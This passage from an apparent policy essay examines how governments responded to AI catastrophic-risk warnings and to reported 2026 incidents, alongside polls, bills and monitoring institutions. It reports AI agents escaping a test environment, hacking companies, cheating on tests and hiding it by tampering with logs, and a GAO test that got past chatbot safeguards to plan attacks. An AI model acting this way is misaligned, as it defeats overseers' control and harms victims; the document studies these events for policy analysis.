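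The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In the larger third study, their rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. The reported P value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall as large as the second study's looks unlikely. Every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

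This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make the public forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a survey respondent can give both problems high scores, but a committee has limited time to divide between them.

Governments' actions in 2023 give the objection only limited support. At Bletchley, three of the four discussions about risks concerned catastrophic ones, and the organisers said that other forums could deal with present harms. But Biden's order, issued two days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models, and most of the EU's AI Act concerns present uses of AI. The critics also continued to attract funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much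 per year as its previous grant.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't show whether talk of catastrophe favours large laboratories. The laboratories' leaders did get access to Sunak and to Congress, and the licensing that Altman proposed might have kept out smaller rivals. But OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, which is hard to explain if they wanted strict rules on catastrophic risk, and SB 53 puts its main duties on the largest developers. A more plausible criticism is that laboratories welcome attention to the danger as long as the resulting rules are light.

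### Whether a disaster was necessary

Governments put catastrophic AI risk on their agendas and passed binding laws about it without a prior disaster, but warnings alone may not have been enough. Researchers had warned about AI for years before ChatGPT with little effect, and governments responded within months of its release. One could reasonably argue that governments still needed a shock and that ChatGPT was one, though it did not cause the harm that people feared.

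The evidence better supports the narrower claim that governments won't impose heavy costs on an industry without a disaster. The request to pause AI training failed, as did SB 1047, which included audits and liability. SB 53 passed after its author had removed most of what the companies disliked. The less demanding request also succeeded in the cases of recombinant DNA and asteroids.

Europe's law is the strongest evidence against even the narrower claim, because it lets the EU fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue. But most of the leading developers are American, so much of the cost falls on companies outside the EU, and the governments that resisted the rules had their own AI companies to protect. The laws in Europe, California and New York also leave companies free to train more capable models, which the signatories of the pause letter had wanted to stop.

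## What the AI incidents of 2026 changed

On July 16, 2026, ten days after Illinois adopted its law on catastrophic AI risk, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, using software tools. Hugging Face did not yet know where the agent had come from. OpenAI announced on July 21 that the agent was its own, and on July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies.

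### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards. It intended to keep the test inside a sealed computer environment, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face and at least one other site, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave a fuller account in September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports his testimony that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it, partly by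 interfering with logs. Painter called the attack "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

Anthropic's three break-ins also happened during security tests. The test environment had stayed connected to the internet after a misunderstanding with a company that helped run the tests.

Criminals were also using AI. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, told the same Senate hearing about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system had steered the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment, but the attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

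### Birkland's conditions

The Hugging Face attack meets most of Birkland's conditions for a potential focusing event. It counted as rare in July, since OpenAI called it unprecedented. Break-ins by AI agents looked less rare after Anthropic disclosed three more, and by late September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was talking about an accelerating number of incidents. If the incidents continue, they may work more like an indicator, as bird flu cases did. But a count of incidents is useful only if companies report them, and Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried at the hearing that many never become public.

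The attack was sudden, since no official outside OpenAI could have prepared for it. It did some harm and showed that agents might do much more. It fits less well with the condition that harm should fall on a definable area or community, because although the victims so far were technology companies, a larger attack could hurt almost anyone who depends on computers.

Officials and the public learned of the attack at nearly the same time, because the victim announced it. Henrys reports in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure, and that Senator Mark Warner spoke to OpenAI staff after the disclosure. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own computers, the company could have decided whether and when to tell anyone.

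### Near misses or precursor harms

Whether the Hugging Face attack was a near miss or precursor harm depends on which catastrophe is meant. Many people fear a large cyberattack that AI carries out without human direction. The attack was precursor harm for that danger, because the agents did the same thing on a small scale and damaged real companies. California's SB 53 lists such attacks among the ways a model might cause a catastrophe, although there is no sign that this one came near the law's threshold.

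Loss of control is a harder case because people did stop these agents, but the attack was a near miss. Hundreds of agents worked together against the wishes of the people running them, and with a more harmful goal they might have done far more damage before anyone noticed. OpenAI had instructed its models to attack computers and had removed their safeguards, so a sceptic could say they did what it asked in the wrong place. This explains the break-in fairly well, but not the cheating or the days of concealment, which OpenAI had not asked for.

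Anthropic's break-ins were also precursor harm for AI cyberattacks, but they are weaker evidence about loss of control because people had mistakenly left the connection open. The Monterrey attack was a near miss for deliberate misuse.

### What the government was already doing

The federal government had become much more active on AI before the Hugging Face attack became public. On June 2, Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI and national security. The same month, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), officials acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users'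 nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls before the end of June.

This episode is some evidence against the claim that governments won't impose heavy costs on an industry without a disaster. Nobody had been hurt, but officials took a leading company's newest products off the market because researchers had shown what one of them could do. However, the controls affected a single company, lasted only weeks and relied on powers the department already had. They are better evidence that officials will act quickly on a demonstration than that they will impose a lasting burden on the industry.

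The *Financial Times* reported on July 1 that officials were already well into negotiations with AI companies over voluntary safety standards. On July 14 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a Treasury-led centre that helps companies and agencies fix software flaws discovered by AI. On July 17 Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models with help from the industry. That report came a day after Hugging Face's announcement and four days before OpenAI's, so the discussions had almost certainly begun before either announcement.

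### The bills of July

Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced a bill on July 21 to test powerful models before their release. According to Henrys, he had proposed mandatory testing by the National Security Agency before OpenAI disclosed the attack that day, and afterwards he cited the attack as a reason for the testing.

Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to slow them down or shut them off. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model does something risky that its developer did not intend.

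Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that the bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power. A company could face a penalty of $2 million a day for not having a kill switch and $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. The larger penalty would be about 15 times the daily revenue that the smallest company covered earns from those systems. Both penalties are larger than SB 53's maximum.

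The bill's main ideas had appeared in earlier California legislation. SB 1047 also required a way to shut models down, and the two thresholds match ones in SB 1047 and SB 53. The attack seems to have created an opening for provisions that others had written years earlier, much as the *Exxon Valdez* spill did for oil liability.

A kill switch would have only partly addressed the Hugging Face attack. Someone has to notice that agents are misbehaving before deciding to turn them off, and these agents had been hiding what they did. A separate bill from six House members comes closer to addressing that problem, since it would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors.

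On July 28 more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a letter known as "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". This is a smaller request than the one in the 2023 pause letter, because a government could help create the option without using it.

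### California's laws and the White House Accord

Governor Newsom signed two more AI safety laws in September. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse explains that SB 813 requires a state agency to designate, by January 1, 2028, independent organisations to assess the risks of new models. AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, so that unregistered firms cannot sell the audits the law covers.

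These laws are binding, and they move California closer to the audits that SB 1047 would have required and SB 53 left out. But legislators had introduced both new laws in early 2025, before the attack. The attack may have made it easier for Newsom to sign them, but it did not prompt them. Neither law includes the kill switch requirement in SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024.

On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to measures such as internal and external safety audits. According to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary but leaves room for later regulation, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

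### The Senate hearing

The clearest direct effect of the attack was a Senate inquiry. In early September Hawley sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about the attack. On September 30 the subcommittee he chairs held a hearing on "rogue AI", which Altman declined to attend.

Hawley wanted AI companies to pay for damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said existing laws might already make the companies liable but would produce years of confusing cases. He urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure, so that a company would be responsible even if it had not been careless. The day before, a campaign group had sued OpenAI under California's computer access law, seeking a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the case "completely without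 merit". Liability would give companies a reason to prevent break-ins like these, but Wiener's argument about underdeterrence still applies to an accident that costs more than the company owns.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." The senators disagreed mostly about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared the worry. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts the internet so tightly would let rogue agents operate freely in its economy.

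In David Tan's model, too, a warning encourages restraint only if each side thinks its rival might hold back. Evidence about China's intentions could therefore affect Congress more than further evidence about the danger.

### The covert test of chatbots

On November 18 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published the results of a secret test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators posed as people planning an attack, using an explosive device in the tests of two platforms and targeting the electricity grid in the other two. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the investigators triggered safeguards on every platform, such as refusals or suspended accounts, but got past all of them and had usable information in less than 12 hours. Experts judged the resulting plans largely viable.

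The GAO acknowledged that the details were not novel and that many were already online. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that the GAO thought the main difference was speed, since the platforms produced in hours what could otherwise take weeks or months. The GAO tested each platform only once, which is too few tests for statistical significance. OpenAI objected that the GAO had used an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). The results are good evidence that a determined person could get past the safeguards of early 2026, but they can't show how often an ordinary criminal would succeed or how much the help would matter.

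Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had requested the study and was due to take over the Senate's homeland security committee in January. She promised that one of its first hearings would be about AI risks and that legislation would be a priority. The GAO began the work in December 2025 and ran its tests in the spring, so the July incidents did not prompt the study. Hassan is a good example of a policy entrepreneur because she requested the study months before she gained the power to schedule hearings on it.

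### The task force and the senators' letter

By October the White House also had a Super Intelligence Task Force, chaired by Jay Clayton. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to him that month to ask for a national strategy on AI safety and cyberdefence. They wrote again on November 18, warning that attacks using AI were outpacing the country's defences and asking for faster use of defensive AI tools and for security standards for AI agents. The second letter suggests that they were not satisfied with the response to the first.

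In their letter, the senators mentioned several incidents, including one in which they said rogue AI had disrupted banking services. The letter came during a week of computer failures that halted American air travel and interfered with some banking. The day before, the country's top homeland security official had blamed those failures on ageing systems rather than cyberattacks. Unrelated breakdowns can make a warning seem more urgent, but they can also draw attention towards repairing old computers. Much of what the senators wanted would protect likely targets from AI without changing how companies develop it, which is the kind of response Leicht expected after a cyberattack.

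### Attention and binding decisions

| Response | Date in 2026 | Under way before July 16? | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's testing bill | July 21 | Probably | No federal law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 23 | Main ideas, yes | No federal law |
| Employees' letter | July 28 | Unclear | Request only |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | September | Yes | Binding state law |
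| White House Accord | September 29 | Talks on voluntary standards, yes | Voluntary |
| Senate hearing on rogue AI | September 30 | No | Inquiry, no law |
| GAO test | November 18 | Yes | Hearings planned |

A great deal of activity on institutional agendas followed the incidents, but the only new binding laws in the table came from bills more than a year old. A firm comparison of attention before and after July would need counts of hearings and floor speeches, like those DeLeo and colleagues made for diseases. Even so, the timing of the inquiry and the House bills makes it very likely that Congress gave the subject more time because of the attack.

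### What the polls show

In September 2026, 64% of Americans told the Associated Press-NORC Center that AI was developing "too fast", while 27% called the speed "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). The share answering "too fast" had been about as high before the summer's incidents, which suggests that it was not a reaction to them.

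RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar question that Fox News asked in January. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives results for February. YouGov (2026) asked in the spring whether AI was advancing too quickly, and asked again in another poll (YouGov, 2026) a few days after OpenAI's disclosure.

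| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Fox News | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| February 17–23 | Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| May 9–11 | YouGov | 71% | Not given | 2% |
| May 29–June 1 | YouGov | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| July 25–27 | YouGov | 63% | 24% | 2% |
| September | AP-NORC | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The two YouGov polls taken before and after the attack are the best comparison, because pollsters word the question differently and Pew also offered "not sure", which 16% chose. The share of YouGov respondents saying "too quickly" fell by two points. The July poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the earlier poll's margin was similar, the attack is unlikely to have raised the share by more than about three points.

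The parties seem to have moved apart. Before the attack, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In late July the figures were 68% and 56%, and in September, when AP-NORC asked a different question, they were about three quarters and half. The gap grew from 5 points to 12 and then to about 25, though results for parts of a sample are less reliable. Trump's opposition to slowing AI down may be one reason. If the trend is real, it could make a bipartisan law harder to pass.

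Voters can also worry about AI without making it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, left AI off their list.

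The incidents apparently did not make AI a leading issue in the November elections. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran mattered most to voters. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), half of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, compared with 74% for energy prices.

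In an AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in mid-September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Very few wanted to stop AI development, and most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Politicians could cite these answers for or against strict rules.

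### Other explanations for the response

AI models had become much better at cyberattacks by the summer, and the government was already responding before July. The sponsors of the kill switch bill cited Anthropic's models and the June export controls as well as the Hugging Face attack. These causes are hard to separate because the attack was also evidence of what the models could do. Without the attack, the White House would probably still have pursued its voluntary standards.

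The heads of the AI laboratories also influenced the policy agenda. In the autumn, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and xAI's Elon Musk called for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but on September 9 it published a call for mandatory national safety requirements and emailed congressional offices urging them to act. OpenAI had just lost control of its agents, so it had an obvious interest in appearing responsible, and it might also have preferred one federal law to many state ones. The laboratories' leaders had given similar warnings in 2023, so the incidents may have influenced both their new appeals and the attention Congress paid to them.

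In September Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating what looked like the most promising Senate bill on AI safety with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. According to LaCasse, people familiar with the talks told Semafor that the senators were acting largely because Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned. Coxon had warned that the race to build self-improving AI might lead to human extinction. This suggests that the attack was not the senators' main motive, and it supports the view that credible warnings can be enough to get officials' attention, though anonymous sources may simplify why senators act. Senators might also have taken less notice of the resignation if AI agents had not attacked several companies that summer.

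The same sources thought this was the only AI safety bill with a realistic chance of passing before the midterms. Congress evidently did not pass it by then, since members still disagreed in December about the main elements of a law.

### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. AI was not among voters' main reasons, but the result may matter more for legislation than the Hugging Face attack did. It gives Hassan control of her committee and removes Republican leaders who, according to the Associated Press, had mostly supported innovation instead of safeguards. In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream has changed largely independently of the problem stream.

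Congress does not appear to have enacted any general law on AI safety by early December. The Associated Press reported on December 4 that several bills and drafts were circulating, some with support from both parties. The leading proposals included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of advanced models, mandatory incident reporting and a kill switch. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence. Members had not agreed on what a final law should include, whether it should override state laws, or whether the Senate needed a new AI committee. In July the House had passed its version of a defence bill, which would set up a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents.

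Trump remains an obstacle because he sees the AI industry as vital to the economy and to competition with other countries. If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

### How much attention a near miss can win

Leicht expected near misses in AI to attract very little political attention. The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence against that as a general rule. Within a week of the first announcement, the White House was monitoring the incident and members of both parties had introduced a bill that cited it. Ten weeks later, the attack was the main subject of a Senate hearing.

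But Leicht's examples were a developer that catches a dangerous model before release and a supplier that refuses a suspicious order. In such cases, nobody outside the company suffers, and the company controls what the public learns. Hugging Face was an independent victim that announced the attack before it knew who was responsible. Anthropic revealed its own three break-ins, which seem to have had less effect, since the Senate inquiry and the lawsuit were both about OpenAI. That may be partly because the attack on Hugging Face was stranger and harder to blame on human error. Near misses that companies discover privately could still go almost unnoticed, as Leicht predicted.

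The attack also has not yet led to a costly binding decision. When the Associated Press took stock in December, more than four months after the attack, Congress had not passed a law. The Oil Pollution Act came seventeen months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, so it is too early to say that Congress has failed to act. The first hearings of 2027 will come at least six months after the attack, and by then members may be responding to newer incidents or to the GAO's report.

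## Which institutional devices exist for AI, and how they compare

Some officials, scientists and companies now have to keep reviewing the danger from AI even if nothing goes wrong, though Congress might wait for another incident before it returns to the subject. By December 2026 there were scientific panels on AI, government testing institutes, reporting laws and company thresholds, most of them less than three years old. They produce a lot of information, but few of them require anyone to act on it.

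| Function | AI device in late 2026 | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Tests by government institutes and nonprofits such as METR | Little, since most developers take part by agreement |
| Advising | International AI Safety Report, UN scientific panel | Nothing, since no government has to reply |
| Reporting | EU and Californian rules, and New York's from January 2027 | Developers must report serious incidents by a deadline |
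| Auditing | Illinois's law, from 2028 | Developers must pass an independent check every year |
| Committing in advance | Developers' capability thresholds | Some state laws make developers follow their own plans |
| Rehearsing | Occasional exercises | Nothing |
| Funding | Budgets for institutes and research | Nothing beyond the current budget |

### Advice that nobody has to answer

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit, is the closest AI equivalent of an IPCC assessment. Yoshua Bengio leads the experts who write it, and they published their second full edition in February 2026. They summarise research and do not recommend policies. They have little evidence on some important questions. For example, according to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, they could not tell whether AI had so far helped cyberattackers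 or defenders more.

The United Nations has a separate panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve for three years and answer to no government or company. It sent its first report to all 193 member states in July 2026. Maria Ressa, who chairs the panel with Bengio, said the report included only findings with broad scientific support, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This standard makes the panel's conclusions hard to dismiss, but it also makes the panel slow to warn of anything new. The panel acknowledges on the web page for its *Preliminary Report* that conclusive evidence may arrive too late for governments to use.

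The panel can work quickly when it has a specific event to study. On September 21 it published a report on the Hugging Face attack, about two months after the company announced it. The experts concluded that the agents had written in their reasoning that their actions were unauthorised, carried them out anyway and tried to hide them (ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026)). The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, so governments will have to discuss the subject again then, but they won't have to decide anything.

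Such advice is probably most useful to countries that cannot test AI models themselves. Most countries cannot, including some rich ones, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models, mostly under voluntary agreements. The American government has gone further. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners because the government had asked for time to assess it. OpenAI then released the model publicly on July 9. This is a stronger check than most written rules provide, but it depends on officials choosing to ask and a company choosing to agree.

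The White House task force on AI also relies on voluntary promises. It started work in October with a 120-day timetable and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The companies that signed the White House Accord have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They also "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the January date (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Fixed dates make broken promises easier to notice, but the accord sets no penalty for them.

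### Reporting and audits

Of all AI policies, reporting laws are most like the duty to report outbreaks under the International Health Regulations. Zhang and colleagues compare the deadlines for reporting AI incidents. The EU's code of practice allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. California allows 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 15 days for other critical incidents. New York's limit will be 72 hours.

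A reporting deadline does not help if the developer has not noticed the incident, and OpenAI's agents spent days hiding what they did. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government agency in June, so the public learned of it about three months late (Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*). WHO can act on news reports and other unofficial sources, and AI regulators will probably need to be able to act on tips from victims and employees in the same way.

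Near misses are another gap. Under California's SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident if it kills or injures someone. If nobody is hurt, it may still count if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happened in a test designed to bring out such deception. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face attack qualified, because it began in a test of hacking rather than deception.

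Companies may also fear that an honest report will hurt them, just as South Africa faced travel bans after it reported the Omicron variant. The EU code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is meant to reduce this fear.

The European Commission can do more than WHO when it is not satisfied. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, how Europe was affected and what they had changed since. An open letter summarised in *Global Rules After the Midterms* (Uuk, 2026) urges the Commission to follow up with its full powers, which range from evaluating models to imposing fines and removing models from the market. The signatories also complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about test results and computing power.

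California has the same weakness, partly by design. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, presents SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma in which early rules may be bad and late rules may be useless. Companies write their own safety plans and disclose the evidence behind them, officials check the claims, and later laws can use what the officials learn. For this to work, California still needs stronger independent evaluators and fuller reports of serious incidents. On November 18 the state published proposals for further legislation, including safety standards and a state role in emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). The proposals also include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

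Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to a summary of Tam in *United States*. The audits measure compliance, so a company could presumably pass by carefully following a weak plan. High scores can also mislead, as those in the Global Health Security Index did before COVID-19.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Several AI companies have published capability thresholds and the precautions they will take if a model crosses one. For example, a company might promise tighter security once a model can give serious help with a biological weapon. People in the field call these "if-then commitments". They resemble the triggers in an emergency plan, and they are attractive because nobody has to predict when a model will reach the threshold.

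The company chooses the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a model crosses one. Competition further weakens companies' promises. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has made any slowdown conditional on its rivals taking verifiable measures. David Tan's model of an AI race suggests why a company might want that condition, but if every company adopted it, each could wait for the others.

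State law makes these promises somewhat firmer. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the plan it has published, though it may change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The EU's code is more useful to governments because developers have to define at least one level of capability that no current model has reached and estimate when their own models might reach it. Governments could use these estimates to prepare before the danger exists. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a comparable voluntary framework in 2025, with "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk.

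### Exercises and money

Governments have done less to rehearse an AI emergency. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran the first federal exercise on an AI security incident, with companies taking part, and it held a second that September. In January 2025 the agency published a guide to voluntary information sharing that used the results. None of the AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the EU appears to require regular exercises, let alone a published list of lessons with a deadline for each, as Baroness Hallett recommended for pandemics.

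Money for AI safety comes mainly from ordinary budgets and short research programmes. Britain's institute, for example, launched a £15 million fund in 2025 for research on keeping AI systems under control. AI doesn't seem to have a standing fund like CEPI, which pays for vaccine development.

### Capability scores as indicators

AI has no count of victims comparable to the bird flu cases that worried Congress in 2005, so people who want an indicator usually use test scores. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR estimates it by giving models tasks of known length, mostly in software, and fitting a curve to the models' success rates.

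METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-5, released the previous August, at 214 minutes. METR later corrected its method, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May it estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The indicator therefore became unreliable just as models reached the range where they might work for days unsupervised. Mauna Loa's carbon dioxide instruments do not have this problem, because they work as well at high concentrations as at low ones.

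METR can write longer tasks, but someone has to time people doing them. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the horizon was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would grow to 1,024 hours in two years, or about half a working year. Paying three skilled people $100 an hour to attempt one task of that length would cost about $307,000, and the model being tested might be out of date before they finished.

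A reliable score wouldn't settle how dangerous a model is, because the time horizon measures what a model can do, not whether it will obey. Two people can accept METR's figure of 16 hours and disagree about what it means: someone who fears loss of control may see a warning, while a sceptic sees a good programming tool. The carbon dioxide level also measures only a cause, but physicists can estimate how much warming a given amount will produce, and nobody has a comparable formula for AI. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) adds that climate researchers know what harms to measure, such as rising seas, whereas analysts of advanced AI cannot yet list everything that might go wrong.

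Using several indicators together should be more robust than relying on one. The EU's AI Office has begun to do this. In November it gave its advisers a review covering capabilities, incidents and how far AI has automated AI research.

### A Climate Change Act for AI

The strongest device in the earlier cases is the UK Climate Change Act, which requires ministers to revisit emissions every year. Parliament could pass a similar law for AI.

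| Part of the Act | For climate | Possible AI version | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Net zero by 2050 | Developers build only models they can show they control | Only if people agree on the test |
| Budget | Tonnes over five years | A limit on computing power or growth in capability | Poorly |
| Independent committee | Climate Change Committee | An AI committee with a right to test models | Yes |
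| Duty to respond | A yearly reply by a fixed date | The same, plus a reply after any serious incident | Yes |

Anyone with the data can calculate whether a country has reached net zero. Checking the AI target requires judgement, because experts would disagree about what evidence shows that a model is under control. Parliament could instead set a maximum yearly chance of catastrophe, such as one in 10,000, but nobody could measure whether the country was meeting it.

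The carbon budget is the hardest part to copy for AI. The closest equivalent to tonnes of carbon is the number of calculations used to build a model, which regulators can count and which the EU and California already use to decide which models their rules cover. But developers keep learning to do more with each calculation, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage every year. If the number of calculations needed to build an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year, it would be 243 times lower after five years. A budget that was strict at the start would by then allow far more dangerous models than intended.

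A limit on capability avoids that problem, but it needs a reliable score and would have to keep up with rapid change. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow almost 33,000-fold within a five-year budget, from 16 hours to more than 260 years of full-time work. The trend may well stop long before that, but nobody could sensibly choose a limit for the end of the period. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence has the same difficulty because its experts report only once every five years. According to *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the experts say in the 2026 edition that few people predicted five years ago where AI would be today.

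Climate damage depends mainly on total emissions, so a country that emits too much one year can make up for it by emitting less the next. With AI, one uncontrollable model might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and its developer could not offset that by building weaker models afterwards.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two Democrats and one Republican in the US House, comes close to an AI budget. It would let CAISI make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities, or the inputs to developing them, may grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the strongest of three serious bills but notes that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon would have grown about 23-fold by then. The commerce secretary could, however, order emergency halts almost at once.

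The committee and the duty to respond transfer to AI much better, because neither needs an agreed unit. An AI committee could report every six months instead of every year, and the law could require ministers to reply within weeks. Neither the UN panel nor the International AI Safety Report can make a government reply. But the reply might have little substance. British judges could find the government's climate plans unlawful partly because the plans had to show how they would meet a numerical budget. Without such a number for AI, a court could check that ministers had replied on time and given reasons, but would find it harder to rule that their policies were inadequate.

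### Planning without a forecast

Governments might agree on what they would need to do in an AI catastrophe even if they can't agree on how likely one is. Existing risk assessments are poorly suited to this kind of planning. Britain's national assessment treats AI as a long-term influence on other risks rather than a possible sudden emergency, and it excludes any risk with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in a year.

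Mengesha and colleagues propose capability-based planning, which defence planners already use. Here a "capability" is something a government can do, such as cutting off a model's access to computing power. They chose four dangers: loss of control, AI-assisted biological attacks, AI cyberattacks and dangerous concentrations of power. For each, they looked for scenarios that differed as much as possible, so that planners would not prepare only for the most familiar one. In an older American exercise, 12 of 15 planning scenarios were about terrorism.

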